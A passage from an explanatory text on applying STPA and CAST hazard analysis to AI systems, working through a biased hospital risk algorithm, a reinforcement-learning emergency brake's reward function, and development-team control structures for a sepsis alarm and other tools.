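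| Controller | Responsibility | Role in the loss | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrators | Distribute medical resources effectively | Approved a model that predicted an imperfect proxy for need | The model was a black box; no feedback on how well it worked in use |
| Engineers | Create a model that helps to do this | Selected the imperfect proxy | Limited awareness of the medical and social context; no better measure available; no feedback from use |
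| Algorithm | Assign patients with complex needs to the programme | Did not assign some of them | It predicted future claims instead of future needs |
| Doctors | Assign patients with complex needs to the programme | Did not assign some of them | The model made automatic assignments; they trusted it; they had a similar bias |

One of the engineers' reasons is hard to accept, because a better measure than total cost seems to have been available. The manufacturer could count chronic conditions in its own national data when it repeated the study, and Walsh and Schulker recommend predicting that number. The engineers may have thought that nothing better was available, but that would be a different finding, a flaw in their process model.

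The entry for doctors also overstates the evidence. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that enrolled patients at random within each band of scores, at the hospital's actual rates. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but they report a P value of 0.83 for the difference, so it could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions within each band would have raised the share to 26.9%. The doctors therefore left most of the problem in place, but an investigator can't tell from these figures whether the doctors shared the bias, trusted the score or followed administrative eligibility rules.

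### Structural flaws and recommendations

Looking at the structure as a whole, Walsh and Schulker find three flaws:

- The algorithm had a great deal of authority over decisions.
- Doctors, administrators and engineers had no feedback about how the model performed in use.
- Communication was poor: administrators and doctors did not know how the model assigned scores, and their knowledge of patients' lives did not reach the people who designed it.

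The first of their four recommendations is to include medical experts and diverse panels in the design and review of the algorithm. This addresses the communication problem directly, but a panel can help only if someone tells it what the label is. A panel told only that the model predicts "risk" has little reason to ask about transport to specialist appointments.

The second is to predict a different quantity, such as the number of active chronic conditions. It has the best support of the four, since Obermeyer and colleagues measured the effect of changing the label. But this count is also a proxy. A patient has to see a doctor to get a diagnosis, so such a label may still undercount illness among people with poor access to care.

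The third recommendation is to collect the algorithm's decisions, remove patients' identities and publish the results so that people outside the engineering team can monitor them. Its value depends on which numbers are published. Average scores would have been reassuring, because Black patients were on average at the 52nd percentile and white patients at the 50th, and so would the accuracy of the cost predictions. Walsh and Schulker suggest tracking the number of chronic conditions among enrolled patients, which could have revealed the problem if the hospital compared Black and white patients with the same score.

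The last recommendation is to explore other ways of dividing the work between people and the model, such as having the model give doctors a recommendation, show them risk factors or audit their decisions. Walsh and Schulker note that this would work only if doctors do not share the model's bias. The enrolment figures support their caution, since doctors already had input on enrolling everyone above the 55th percentile.

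The slides give a reason for each recommendation, but they don't include the responsible person or the follow-up check that CAST's last step requires. Assigning responsibility matters here because hospital administrators can change how doctors use a score, but the manufacturer has to change the label.

### The label as an inadequate control action

Walsh and Schulker write that the engineers "selected proxy variable when proxy variable gave an imperfect measure of patient need". This statement correctly pairs an action with a context, but the context is too broad. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that there is no single, precise way to measure health. Every available label is imperfect, so any choice the engineers made would count as a mistake under this statement.

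A fuller version names the error and connects it to the hazard:

*The manufacturer's engineers provide next year's medical expenditure as the training label when equally ill patients have unequal expenditure and hospitals will use the score to allocate care by need. As a result, the system does not enrol some high-risk patients.*

This is an action taken in a context where it is unsafe. The same label could be harmless in another context, such as an insurer using the score only to forecast its total spending. The statement also leads to a checkable constraint: engineers must not use expenditure as a label for need unless they have compared the expenditure of equally ill patients across the groups the programme serves.

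The administrators' approval of the model is a separate inadequate control action. If they did not test the scores against illness before release, that is another, and it is a fault in the evaluation rather than in the label.

The next step is to explain why the engineers chose this label. The evidence is much stronger for some causal factors than for others.

| Class of causal factor | Possible explanation | Basis |
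|---|---|---|
| Process model | The engineers believed that cost was close enough to need | Inference from their choice; cost and illness do rise together |
| Feedback | Cost predictions were accurate for both groups, and nobody reported how ill patients were at each score | Obermeyer and colleagues measured the accuracy; Walsh and Schulker infer the missing reports |
| Control algorithm | The engineers judged a label by how accurately a model could predict it | Inference from industry practice |
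| Coordination and communication | People who knew about barriers to care had no part in choosing the label | Walsh and Schulker's inference |
| Context and environment | Claims data were easy to get, and the programmes were partly meant to save money | Obermeyer and colleagues' account of the industry |

The optimiser is not in the table because nothing suggests that it malfunctioned. It found parameters that predicted cost well, which was its objective.

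Industry practice deserves more weight than the slides give it. The Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost. Non-profit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies built similar tools. An engineer who chose cost was therefore following most of the field and could cite the Society's report in support. Investigators who attribute the choice to "limited awareness of medical and social context" might recommend training for one team, when the whole industry also needed to change how it evaluated these algorithms.

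The algorithm's stated goal was to predict complex health needs, but if a programme exists to save money, the patients with the highest future costs are reasonable candidates. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that the manufacturer's choice of label was reasonable on these grounds, but they add that the programmes do not reduce costs overall. The programmes work mainly by preventing the crises that send people to hospital, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. So even a hospital that cared only about money might have done better with avoidable cost as the label.

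Using any of these labels means assuming that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most from the programme. The hospital wanted to find the patients who would benefit most, but it used need as a proxy for benefit and cost as a proxy for need. Some very ill patients may gain little from an extra nurse. Finding out who gains would require a study of the programme's effect on different patients, and neither the new label nor the CAST analysis addresses this.

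### How far the analysis reaches into the pipeline

The analysis traces why a patient didn't get a place in the care-management program back to the choice of cost as a proxy label, an engineering decision made before the hospital used the model. An investigation confined to the hospital could have stopped at "the algorithm underestimated her risk". The choice of a proxy label also fits into an ordinary control loop, so CAST needs no new concept to describe it.

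But the whole pipeline appears as a single step, training. An investigator would also want to know who proposed the label, whether anyone suggested alternatives, what tests the manufacturer ran and what its sales staff told hospitals. Walsh and Schulker draw the boundary around the healthcare system and place the engineers inside it, next to the hospital's administrators, but the engineers worked for a commercial supplier. Obermeyer and colleagues do not name the company, which the AI Incident Database's *Incident 124* identifies as Optum. If the supplier were drawn separately, an investigator could examine the missing feedback by asking what a hospital and its supplier had agreed to tell each other.

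Walsh and Schulker also had to work from an outside audit. The audit is unusually good evidence of what the algorithm predicted and what followed, but poor evidence of what the engineers believed, because the auditors had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished. The reasons in the CAST tables are therefore mostly plausible hypotheses, similar to the scenarios in an STPA. A full CAST investigation would draw on interviews with the engineers and on their design documents, neither of which the slides cite.

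The Software Engineering Institute has since presented work on STPA, the forward-looking method. *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) covers a version of STPA for security, and an April 2026 webcast (Software Engineering Institute, 2026) introduced STPA for systems that include AI.

### The survey of 100 incidents

Incident 124 is the only case that Walsh and Schulker work through with CAST. For their survey, they drew on incidents in the database that coders had labeled with a harm classification from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) puts the number of these incidents at 214. Walsh and Schulker kept those in which an AI system was involved and somebody suffered or narrowly escaped tangible harm.

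The most common losses were injury and property damage, which occurred mainly with mobile systems such as vehicles and sometimes with tools that support medical decisions. An AI system can also cause a loss without controlling a machine. Loss of freedom and loss of income or benefits were common too, and came mainly from software used in courts, social services and workplaces, often when a system led to a sanction or withheld a benefit.

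The conclusion that neither the losses nor the hazards are specific to AI is probably right, but the selection made that conclusion likely from the start. The classification defines tangible harm as injury, loss or damage, so it would have excluded any less familiar kind of harm before the counting began.

Incident 124 only partly supports their more tentative suggestion that the unsafe control actions may be specific to AI. A hospital that used a spreadsheet to enrol the patients with the highest bills would have passed over people like Beth in the same way. Training made it harder to connect the choice with its effect. An administrator can see that a spreadsheet sorts patients by their bills, but can't tell from a trained model's "risk score" that it is a forecast of spending.

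### What incident records leave out

Incident 124 is unusually well documented because researchers obtained the algorithm's inputs and its label. Most records in incident databases are based on much less evidence. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) explains that these databases rely mainly on news and trade media and lack the investigators that aviation has. It cites critics who say that media reports don't contain enough information for developers to avoid repeating a mistake.

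Even the record for Incident 124 is a poor guide to the pipeline, because its date is roughly when the public learned of the problem. The Japanese version of the AI Incident Database entry dates the incident to 24 October 2019, one day before the date on the *Science* paper. The patients in the study had received their scores between 2013 and 2015, and the engineers had chosen the label before that.

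Violet Turri, a colleague of Walsh and Schulker at the institute, has studied such gaps for several years. In *Why We Need to Know More*, Turri and Dzombak compared the fields in three public incident databases and found that they tended to cover where an incident happened and in which sector, but to miss critical information about causes, impacts and responses. They recommended recording changes to the data set and each retraining of the model, and said that information about training and test data may be critical for finding underlying causes.

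In May 2026 Turri returned to the subject at a workshop on AI incidents held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026) lists data updates, retraining and the response to an earlier incident as points in a system's life when things can go wrong. Her proposals include a mandatory federal repository of first-hand reports that officials could investigate, and a channel through which engineers could describe failures anonymously. Such a channel might supply an account from someone who was there when the team chose the label, which the audit of the care algorithm could not.

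She also proposes linking incident reports to public registries of AI systems, so that investigators can trace a system's full lifecycle. Existing government registries list high-level details such as a system's purpose, inputs, outputs, techniques and responsible parties. An entry for the care algorithm could have accurately listed its purpose as finding patients with complex needs, its input as insurance claims and its output as a risk score, without mentioning cost. To help in a case like this, a registry would also need to record what the model learned to predict and when its developers last changed it.

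## An emergency brake trained by reinforcement learning

The CAST analysis of the care algorithm shows training as a single step. DeepSTPA, a version of STPA that Yi Qi, Yi Dong and colleagues published in 2023, splits training into a series of control loops and looks for unsafe control actions in each. Its worked example is a car's automatic emergency brake, with a controller trained by reinforcement learning. The choice of reward therefore matters as much as the choice of label did in the care algorithm.

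The DeepSTPA team first surveyed 31 papers on STPA and systems with learned components. They compared the papers on five points, including what the analysts studied, how they modified STPA and which processes they modelled. By the team's count, only two of the 31 modelled the development process.

An analysis of the finished system can still find many problems. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) describes ordinary STPA on an uncrewed US aircraft whose neural networks had learned to fly in simulation. The analysts treated the learned agents as a black box that "could do anything at any time" and asked whether the rest of the aircraft and the test crew could cope. They found that the limits on the agents' commands checked only the size of each command, so an unsafe combination of commands could get through. The remote pilot also had no direct indication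 of whether an agent was in control. These findings helped the crew prepare for the flights, but a developer can't learn from them what to change in the training.

### Across the lifecycle and down into the network

DeepSTPA extends the control structure to cover the lifecycle stages of environment preparation, training, evaluation and deployment. It also divides the learned component into finer functions, down to the individual layers of its neural network. A layer is a group of simple calculations that takes numbers from the layer before it and passes its results to the next.

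Members of the same group had already tried both directions with another method. In *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022) adapted Hazard and Operability Analysis (HAZOP) from the chemical industry. A HAZOP team applies guide words such as "no", "more" or "part of" to each element of a design to imagine how it could deviate from the designers' intent. Qi and colleagues did this for an underwater robot that has to find its dock, at three levels: the whole robot, the development of its vision system, and the inside of the vision network.

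Qi and colleagues call a problem at the lower two levels a latent hazard, because it can't cause harm until hardware acts on the result. A CAST investigator could use the same distinction. A mistake in training explains a crash only if it got through evaluation and then affected what the brakes did.

### The braking agent

DeepSTPA's example is based on a braking system that Chae, Kang and colleagues built and tested in simulation, described in *Autonomous Braking System via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017). A car approaches a pedestrian who may cross the road or stay where they are. The agent receives the car's speed and the pedestrian's relative position at the last five time steps. Every tenth of a second, it chooses between not braking and braking at 2.9, 5.9 or 9.8 metres per second squared.

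The agent is a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates action values. An action value, Q(s, a), is the total discounted reward to expect after taking action a in situation s and then following the policy. In use, the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. In training, the program works out the error

δ = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the next situation, and the maximum is over the four actions a′ available there. If δ is positive, things went better than the network had estimated, and the program raises the estimate.

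The program keeps past moments in a replay memory and trains on random samples from it, so it can learn from the same moment more than once. Chae and colleagues kept 10,000 moments, but collisions were so rare that few of these involved one, and the total reward per episode kept fluctuating. They added a second store of 1,000 moments from collisions, which they call a trauma memory. Each training step then used 32 moments from the first store and 10 from the second, and the total reward per episode became steady after about 2,000 episodes.

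This is an upstream loop that worked. The engineers saw from the learning curve that training was unstable, worked out why, and changed the data the optimiser received.

### From the road back to the simulator

Suppose a car with this brake hits somebody. The investigator examines the deployment stage and finds that the agent chose not to brake, or braked too late. The investigator then uses DeepSTPA's structure to search back through the earlier stages.

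At the evaluation stage, the investigator would ask whether the tests covered this kind of encounter. Chae and colleagues varied the time to collision, which is how soon the car would reach the pedestrian if nothing changed, and ran 10,000 trials at each value. There were no collisions at 1.5 seconds or more, but the car hit the pedestrian in 0.74% of trials at 1.3 seconds and in 61.29% at 0.9 seconds. Chae and colleagues report that the agent braked fully in these cases but the car was going too fast to stop.

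The questions at the training stage are about the reward and the two memories, and those at the environment stage are about the simulated world. The pedestrians in it crossed at 2 to 4 metres per second, or about 7 to 14 kilometres per hour, which is faster than most people walk. One of the official European crash-avoidance tests that Chae and colleagues simulated uses a pedestrian at 5 kilometres per hour, and the agent passed that test despite the difference in speed. But the simulated pedestrians either crossed the road or stayed put, and none stopped halfway or turned back. If the victim did either, the investigator could ask why the scenarios left this out, who wrote them, and whether anyone compared them with real crossings.

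### The reward as a control action

The first of DeepSTPA's five unsafe control actions for the brake is an incomplete reward function. With the weights that Chae and colleagues published, their reward at each moment is

r = −(0.001d² + 0.1) · Δv − (0.01v² + 100) · c

where d is the distance to the pedestrian in metres, Δv is the speed the car has just lost, v is its speed, and c is 1 in a collision and 0 otherwise. The first part discourages early braking. The second part penalises a collision, and more so at higher speed. Chae and colleagues made the penalty depend on speed so that the agent would slow down even when it could not avoid a collision.

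The published weights make this incentive weak. The collision penalty is 102.25 at 15 metres per second and 100.25 at 5 metres per second. The simulation counts anything closer than 3 metres as a collision, so a car doing 5 metres per second, 4 metres from a crossing pedestrian, would have to stop within 1 metre to avoid one, and it can't. Slowing to 4 metres per second would add 0.116 in braking penalty and take only 0.09 off the collision penalty, so the agent scores better if it doesn't slow down. At 15 metres per second the same reduction would be worthwhile, because it takes 0.29 off the collision penalty.

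The agent braked fully in the collisions that Chae and colleagues examined, so this flaw may never have affected its behaviour. But a collision rate would be a poor way to check, since it counts slow and fast impacts equally. The reward also has no term for the car behind or the passengers, although Chae and colleagues call for comfortable braking in their introduction.

In STPA terms, the unsafe control action is that the engineers provide this reward when it gives a faster impact a better score than a slower one. The reward is the content of that action, as the cost label was in the care algorithm. The resulting constraint, that the reward must rank a slower impact above a faster one, is easy to check before training.

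Such mistakes are common in research on automated driving. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined reward functions from 19 publications and proposed eight sanity checks. One is to take two drives where people would agree which is better and see whether the reward function ranks them the same way, which would catch the problem with the slow impact. Another is to look for attributes the reward function omits, such as effects on other road users.

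They judged that 13 of the 19 publications used reward shaping, which rewards behaviour the designer thinks will lead to good results, as well as the results themselves. One of these reward functions penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. The braking agent's penalty for early braking looks similar, since it applies to a way of driving rather than to the time passengers lose.

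Reward designers often get poor feedback. Knox and colleagues report, anecdotally, that designers commonly judge a reward by training an agent and watching what it does. If they then adjust the reward until the agent behaves better, they may fix one habit and create others that nobody examines. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning in the context of Autonomous Driving* (2024) found no comprehensive framework for validating such rewards apart from the eight checks, and adds that it is impractical to check by hand whether a reward encourages unwanted behaviour in a task as complex as driving. An investigator should therefore hesitate to blame one engineer for an incomplete reward.

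### A gap in the action values

DeepSTPA's fifth unsafe control action is a gap in the estimated action values. The maximum in the formula for δ is a well-known source of such a gap. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) explains that taking a maximum over estimates favours those that are too high.

Suppose that four actions are all really worth −10, and that the network's estimate for each is either 2 too high or 2 too low, with equal chance and independently of the others. The highest estimate is −8 unless all four are too low, which happens one time in 16. The highest estimate therefore averages −8.25, although every action is worth −10. The formula then passes this overestimate back to the moment before, and training can spread it further.

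Overestimates can lead to a hazard when they change which action the agent chooses. For example, the network might overrate "no braking" by more than it overrates "brake hard" when somebody is about to step out. If it overrates all four actions by the same amount, the agent's choice stays the same. The word "gap" leaves out this context, and it describes a state of the network, not an action. It would be closer to STPA to say that the engineers release the agent when its estimates are wrong enough to make it brake too late.

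DeepSTPA derives four requirements from its causal scenarios for the gap. They include a replay memory, which Chae and colleagues' agent already had, but not Double DQN, the remedy that the 2015 paper proposed. Double DQN uses one network to choose the best next action and another to estimate its value. In the example with four actions, an independent second set of estimates would average −10, the correct value, for the chosen action. In practice the second network is an older copy of the first, so it may share some of its errors. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes Double DQN as a partial correction.

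DeepSTPA also uses "human error" as an explanation, which STAMP rejects. Bowers and Thomas show how an analyst can go further. In their scenario, an uncrewed aircraft abandons its landing when it is low on fuel, and the remote operator does not order it to land. The operator believes the aircraft is about to land anyway, because the ground has reported an acceptable crosswind. However, the aircraft's software has estimated from the aircraft's sideways motion higher up that the crosswind is too strong. The operator's display does not show this estimate.

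The same approach works for the engineers of the brake. They might release an agent with inflated estimates because the curve they watched showed only the total reward per episode, which can be steady while the estimates are too high. Plotting the estimates alongside the rewards the agent actually received would give them the missing feedback, and both numbers are available in a simulator. In DeepSTPA's defence, writing "human error" at least puts the developers in the analysis, and a team could use the phrase as a heading and list the reasons under it.

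### Is a kernel size a control action?

DeepSTPA's fourth unsafe control action concerns the kernel size of a layer. A kernel is a small grid of weights that a convolutional layer moves across an image to detect a pattern, such as an edge. With a 3 × 3 kernel, the layer processes nine pixels at a time.

A kernel size is a design parameter, like the diameter of a brake disc, rather than a control action. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes control actions as "directives or commands". The example also fits Chae and colleagues' agent badly, because its network has no convolutional layers. The network receives 15 numbers instead of an image, and the simulation supplies the pedestrian's position. Kernel size would matter in a system that had to find the pedestrian in a camera image.

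The best reply is that somebody chose the kernel size. If engineers set it without testing the network on small, distant pedestrians, their choice of kernel size is a control action over the training run. But then the engineers are the controllers, and the analysis doesn't need a control loop for each layer. A single layer also has little effect on its own, because a later layer can make up for a small kernel in an earlier one. Two 3 × 3 layers in a row, for example, cover an area of 5 × 5 pixels.

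*UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) places such parameters better. It cites DeepSTPA and extends STPA in the same two directions, for a system that steers, accelerates and brakes a car on motorways. In its analysis, the unsafe control action is training that leaves the perception module poor at detecting small objects on the road. The network's architecture appears one step later, as a causal scenario alongside too few examples and poor labelling. This placement is more useful to an investigator, who could retrain the network with a different architecture or more examples and see which change helped.

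### Wrong, invalid, incomplete, perturbed

Under "provided when unsafe", DeepSTPA adds four qualifiers to help an analyst think of ways something could be unsafe. The table applies each qualifier's everyday meaning to the braking reward.

| Qualifier | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | The value is allowed but unsuitable | The fixed penalty for a collision is 1 instead of 100, so a tenth of a second of hard braking at 50 metres costs more than hitting someone at 10 metres per second |
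| Invalid | The value breaks a rule for what is allowed | One of the weights is negative, although the formula requires positive ones |
| Incomplete | Something necessary is missing | The reward has no term for the car behind |
| Perturbed | Noise or tampering has changed the value | An attacker alters the weights before training starts |

Two of these have clear forerunners in the group's HAZOP method. Qi and colleagues redefined the guide word "part of" to mean an incomplete structure, definition or setting, and they treated data contaminated by an attacker as a security threat.

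The categories overlap, since an incomplete reward is also a wrong one. They are still useful because people often take an action in training but leave something out. Without a qualifier for this, analysts can classify similar omissions differently. Kou and colleagues classify a simulator without weaving traffic at motorway junctions as "not provided", and one without high-contrast tunnel entrances as "provided improperly". In both cases the developers supplied a set of scenarios that lacked something, so "incomplete" would cover both. The qualifiers classify actions, and whether they also identify new kinds of cause is a separate question.

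### Against ordinary STPA

The DeepSTPA team rated their own method and ordinary STPA on six attributes. They rated the cost of ordinary STPA as low and the cost of DeepSTPA as higher. Kou and colleagues made a similar table but rated the cost of ordinary STPA as high, and neither rating is a measurement.

Other evidence suggests that the analysis takes considerable effort even without the extra loops. Hong and colleagues cite research in which people found STPA potentially useful but too slow for rapid development, and developers often lacked the expertise. For the uncrewed aircraft, the flight testers held three sessions of two to five days each, some of which included training, and their analysis left out the inside of the learned agents. A carmaker might well accept more work for an emergency brake that will go into many cars, but it would want to know what it is likely to find by doing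 that work.

The self-assessment doesn't show that ordinary STPA would have missed the unsafe control actions, although it is a reasonable way to present a new method and readers can examine the actions for themselves. Leveson's control structure includes development, so a team that included the engineers and their simulator in its diagram could find the incomplete reward with the standard four forms of unsafe control action. The same applies to UniSTPA. Kou and colleagues list 14 unsafe control actions, 11 of which arise before deployment, and they say that most would remain undetected with the traditional focus on operation. That result is almost automatic, because they compare their diagram with one that contains only the finished car. A fairer test would give two teams the same system and boundary, assign each team one method, and compare what they found and how long they took.

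Later work has taken up DeepSTPA's treatment of the lifecycle more readily than its treatment of the network's layers. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) cites DeepSTPA but treats the neural network as a black box. It analyses a simulated delivery drone that learned to fly by reinforcement learning, and divides the drone's mission into three phases: take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. It then looks for loss scenarios experimentally by changing the conditions in one phase at a time.

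In the obstacle phase, the drone had to get past a tree. It always succeeded in still air and in a light breeze, and succeeded in 95% of attempts in a wind of 4.5 metres per second. The rate fell to 55% at 9 metres per second and 40% at 18. Senczyszyn and colleagues concluded that the training had included too little wind. They added training stages with increasing wind and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles. An investigator could check this kind of explanation by retraining the drone, which is harder to do when the explanation is based on a single layer.

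Their conclusion that the drone is safe in winds of up to 4.5 metres per second is less convincing. Even in still air, it sometimes flew closer to the tree than the required 0.25 metres, which is one of the hazards they list. They also recorded only 20 baseline flights. A drone that crashed in one flight out of ten would still have about a 12% chance of completing 20 flights without a crash.

Senczyszyn and colleagues leave the results of the retraining to future work, so it is not yet clear whether the extra wind and the new penalty made the drone safer.

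## Four AI projects with development teams drawn as controllers

DeepSTPA organises the upstream loops by training stage and network layer. Two other projects organise them by who does the work, so a data team or a product team appears in the diagram as a controller with its own beliefs and feedback. Both projects use STPA to look for ways four AI systems could cause a loss, and they don't explain an accident in any of them.

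The larger project is Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE), a guide to STPA for people who build machine learning products. Shalaleh Rismani, Roel Dobbe and AJung Moon first published it in 2024. They developed it on three cases: an alarm that predicts late-onset sepsis in preterm infants, an insulin controller trained by reinforcement learning, and a text-to-image tool for a filmmaker's storyboards. The smaller project, at the Aerospace Corporation in the US, covers a tool that searches internal reports for risks.

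### How the PHASE team worked

One member of the team did most of the analysis and consulted different people for each case. For the sepsis alarm, the analyst read published articles and talked to two experts who had helped build it for a Dutch hospital. For the insulin controller, the analyst met two reinforcement learning experts every two weeks from February to August 2023. The storyboard case drew on a workshop with 15 participants and interviews with eight more. It also builds on *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Delos Santos and Moon, 2023), which applied STPA to text-to-image models at the same three stages, alongside a method that lists how each part or step could fail.

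The sepsis alarm was running in shadow mode, making predictions that clinicians did not act on. The insulin controller was still a research project.

The rest of the team reviewed the diagrams, and the analyst checked the hazards against the literature and with experts. These checks are a sensible way to weed out implausible hazards, but they are less likely to reveal hazards the analyst overlooked. The team recommends that several analysts with different backgrounds do the analysis and compare their lists. It has also tried the guide in a graduate course and in workshops, and revised it in response.

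Each part of the storyboard case took 10 to 12 hours, which is less than one might expect, but the analyst already knew STPA well.

### Three boundaries for each system

PHASE draws the system boundary around an activity, such as preparing the data, instead of around the model. The analyst decides how many boundaries to draw. The team drew three for each case and made a control diagram for each boundary, nine diagrams in all.

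| System | Activity inside the boundary | Main controllers | One of the hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alarm | Collecting and processing data | Data collection team, hospital database manager, data processing team | The training data have wrong labels |
| Sepsis alarm | Developing and evaluating the model | Data scientists | Nobody can interpret the model's output |
| Sepsis alarm | Using the alarm on the ward | Physician, and sometimes the alarm | The physician diagnoses sepsis too late |
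| Insulin controller | Designing the learning agent | Developer | In simulation, the agent gives too large a dose |
| Insulin controller | Running the device | Learning agent, insulin pump, glucose monitor | The device gives the patient too large a dose |
| Insulin controller | Caring for the patient | Physician, caregiver, device | The physician can't monitor the patient |
| Text-to-image tool | Processing data | Responsible AI team, product team, automatic filter | The training data contain harmful content |
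| Text-to-image tool | Combining the model with safety filters | The same two teams, the filters and the model | The tool can't produce an image |
| Text-to-image tool | Making a storyboard and video | Client, filmmaker, viewer | The video spreads false and harmful information |

In the sepsis project, the data collection team requests infants' records from the database manager. The processing team separates the controls from the sepsis cases and balances the two groups. Data scientists then choose a type of model, search for good settings, and run a simulation that replays the records over time. The data set is a controlled process in the first diagram and an input in the second.

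PHASE draws physicians' advice to the data scientists as a sideways arrow rather than a control action, because the advice doesn't constrain what the data scientists do. This distinction is useful in an investigation. If a physician warned the team about a variable and the team used it anyway, the investigator would want to know whether the physician could have stopped them.

The alarm's place in the ward's control structure depends on hospital policy. It is feedback to physicians if they may ignore it, but a controller above them if the hospital requires them to act on it. The team drew a separate diagram for the second case. A CAST investigator would have to find out which diagram applied on the day of the accident, since physicians may in practice have to act on an alarm that the written policy lets them ignore.

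Giving each activity its own hazards lets the analyst examine a data team before anyone has trained a model. But some of the links from these hazards to losses are doubtful. The PHASE team links wrong labels to a possible loss of life but does not link a data set that is too small to the same loss, even though a model trained on too few cases could also miss sepsis. The team also lists inadequate evaluation of the model as a hazard. It would be better to treat this as a missing control action by the data scientists, and to define the hazard as the hospital relying on an alarm without anyone having counted the cases it misses.

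### Variables that carry the doctors' suspicion

The sepsis alarm is supposed to warn physicians before they suspect an infection. One hazard in the data collection diagram is that the training data include variables that exist only because a physician already suspected sepsis. Machine learning engineers call this label leakage, because the inputs contain information about the answer.

The following numbers are invented. A hospital has records of 1,000 infants, 100 of whom developed sepsis. The data team includes a variable for whether a physician ordered a blood culture (a lab test for bacteria in the blood) shortly before the diagnosis, or at a comparable time for infants without sepsis.

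| Blood culture | Infants with sepsis | Infants without sepsis | Share with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| Not ordered | 10 | 810 | 1.2% |

A model that uses only this variable learns to predict a risk of 50% when there is an order and 1.2% when there isn't. With an alarm threshold of 20%, it catches 90 of the 100 cases and gives a false alarm for 90 of the 900 other infants. It would do about as well on test records from the same hospital, so the data scientists would probably be pleased with it.

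Now suppose the hospital uses the model as intended, hours earlier, before anyone suspects a problem. No physician has ordered a culture, so the model gives every infant a risk of 1.2%, when the true figure for the group is 10%. The alarm never sounds early enough to give physicians new information, and the low score could falsely reassure someone who was about to order a test.

A real model would use many variables, so the leak would probably be partial and harder to notice. For example, if nurses take an infant's temperature more often once a physician is worried, the number of readings indicates that worry even when every reading is normal.

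In STPA terms, the data collection team provides variables that physicians record after they suspect sepsis, but the model has to give a warning before that point. Every entry and label may be accurate, so checking the records against the patients' charts would find no errors, just as checking the insurance claims would not have revealed the problem with the care algorithm.

The PHASE team suggests two causes that fit this case: the data team did not ask physicians which data to collect, and nobody inspected the data properly. An investigator could add a flaw in the data team's process model. The data team treats a blood culture order as information about the infant and overlooks that it also reflects the physician's judgment. Testing reinforces this mistake because the leaking variable improves the score.

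The diagram leaves out the clinicians, although they are most likely to know which entries follow a suspicion. It also shows the collection and processing teams as separate controllers, but in this project they were the same people. This gives the impression that there was a second team, which might have questioned the choice of variables.

One remedy is to cut off each record at the first sign of suspicion and train only on what came before. This requires knowing when the suspicion began, but a physician may have been worried for an hour before writing anything down. Another remedy is to replay the records hour by hour and measure how long before the physician's first action the alarm sounds. The invented model's alarm would never sound before that action.

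Nothing suggests that the Dutch model has this flaw. *Development and clinical impact assessment of a machine-learning model for early prediction* (2023), the original study of the model, describes it as based on routinely collected data and assesses its clinical impact by simulation on records over time. This is the right kind of test if it compares the alarms with the start of suspicion and not only with the final diagnosis. The use of "routinely collected" data is only a limited safeguard, because the phrase could mean that nurses took the same measurements from every infant on a fixed schedule, or only that the data were already in the hospital's records.

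### A data set whose makers have moved on

Second, the PHASE team found no feedback between the developers of text-to-image models and the makers of the data set, which another group has often collected and processed earlier. The team describes such gaps between teams as common across its three cases.

An invented example shows what can go wrong without this feedback. A group collects a million captioned images, of which 50,000 have captions that mix English with words from other languages. It runs a filter meant to remove images with captions in other languages. The filter deletes 2% of the ordinary images and 60% of the mixed ones, leaving 931,000 ordinary images and 20,000 mixed ones. The mixed share falls from 5% to 2.1%.

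Two years later, a different company trains a model on the 951,000 images that remain. Users complain that it draws certain dishes and festivals badly. The developers see that only 2.1% of the captions are mixed and conclude that images with mixed captions are rare on the web. They pay for a new collection from the same sources and pass it through the same filter, which again removes most of what they need. Recovering the 30,000 images that the filter had deleted would have cost much less.

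Both groups have an inaccurate process model. The developers don't know what the filter removed, and the makers don't know that anybody needed the removed data. A written description of the data set could correct the developers' process model, but the makers would have to list what they deleted as well as what they kept. To correct the makers' process model, the developers would have to report how the data worked in a trained model, which the makers can't observe for themselves.

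An arrow from the developers to the makers of the data set closes the loop only if somebody is there to receive complaints and change the filter. If the makers finished their project and broke up, the investigator has found a missing controller as well as missing feedback, and could sensibly recommend making somebody responsible for the data set for as long as people train on it. If the makers still exist but belong to another organisation, the investigator would need to find out whether they ever agreed to hear from users of their data.

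Communication can also fail between teams in the same company. In the data processing diagram, the responsible AI team sets requirements for the data, and the product team designs the filters and chooses their thresholds. The analysis found 22 potential unsafe control actions, several involving requirements that arrive too late or not at all. In one scenario, the responsible AI team has too many reviews to do at once. The product team can't wait, so it processes the data with old filters meant for something else.

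In another scenario, the product team also contributes to the delay by not explaining who will use the tool until late in the project, so the responsible AI team has to write generic requirements. Investigators who interviewed only one of these teams would probably blame the other.

### Three types of action and three types of scenario

The PHASE team sorts unsafe control actions into three types:

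- Functional actions come from a controller that does not work properly. For example, an insulin pump fails to release the dose a patient needs.
- Poor design decisions or misuse include a data team's choice of the wrong clinical variables and a developer's choice of a filter threshold that lets harmful images through.
- Failures of communication or coordination include incomplete safety requirements and deadlines that leave developers no time to meet them.

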